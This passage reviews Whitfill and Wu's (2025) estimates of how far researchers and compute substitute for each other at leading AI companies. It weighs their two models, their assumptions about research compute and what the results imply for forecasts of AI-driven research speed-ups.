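In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more computing hardware, which depends on whether labour can replace compute in research. Each of their 27 observations covers one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024.

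The method relies on prices. A company that can easily swap researchers for compute will do so when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If it minimises its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

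Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model. As AI systems grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. Research would then depend on how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can afford, rather than on its total FLOP. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as each FLOP got cheaper. The second model gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

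So the same 27 observations suggest that compute and labour replace each other easily or not at all, depending on how one describes an experiment. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is right. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did.

There is also little data on research compute, where it matters most. Companies don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction is constant, getting it wrong doesn't affect the results, but if it changes over time, it could distort both of them. The assumption is a particular problem for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge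 that this could make the second model's estimate badly wrong.

They say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. That is true of the second model, where σ stays near or below zero. But in the first model, recalculating the price of compute lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though not clearly different from it. Of all their estimates, this is the closest to the value assumed in Davidson's joint unit.

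Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues say compute for experiments could become a bottleneck if it strongly complements what AI systems can do, and Tadepalli mentions the same possibility but leaves it out of his model. Even a firm answer would only partly determine the joint unit, because these studies concern the compute researchers use to find better algorithms, while Davidson's C is the compute in the largest system, which can improve that system directly.

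A low σ would also undermine Davidson's exchange rate, since X stays fixed only if σ = 1. Between 1956 and 2020, compute grew by about 15 more orders of magnitude than research did, so X could have changed a great deal.

Labour and compute are also becoming harder to tell apart. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, and leaving out 2024, the most doubtful year, barely changes their estimates. For later years their model adds AI workers to the human ones:

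L = H + AK/c

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K here is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute that one AI worker needs. Once the second term is large, a company can buy labour by buying compute. Counting only people then misses much of the research, and counting the AI workers as well puts compute on both sides of the joint unit.
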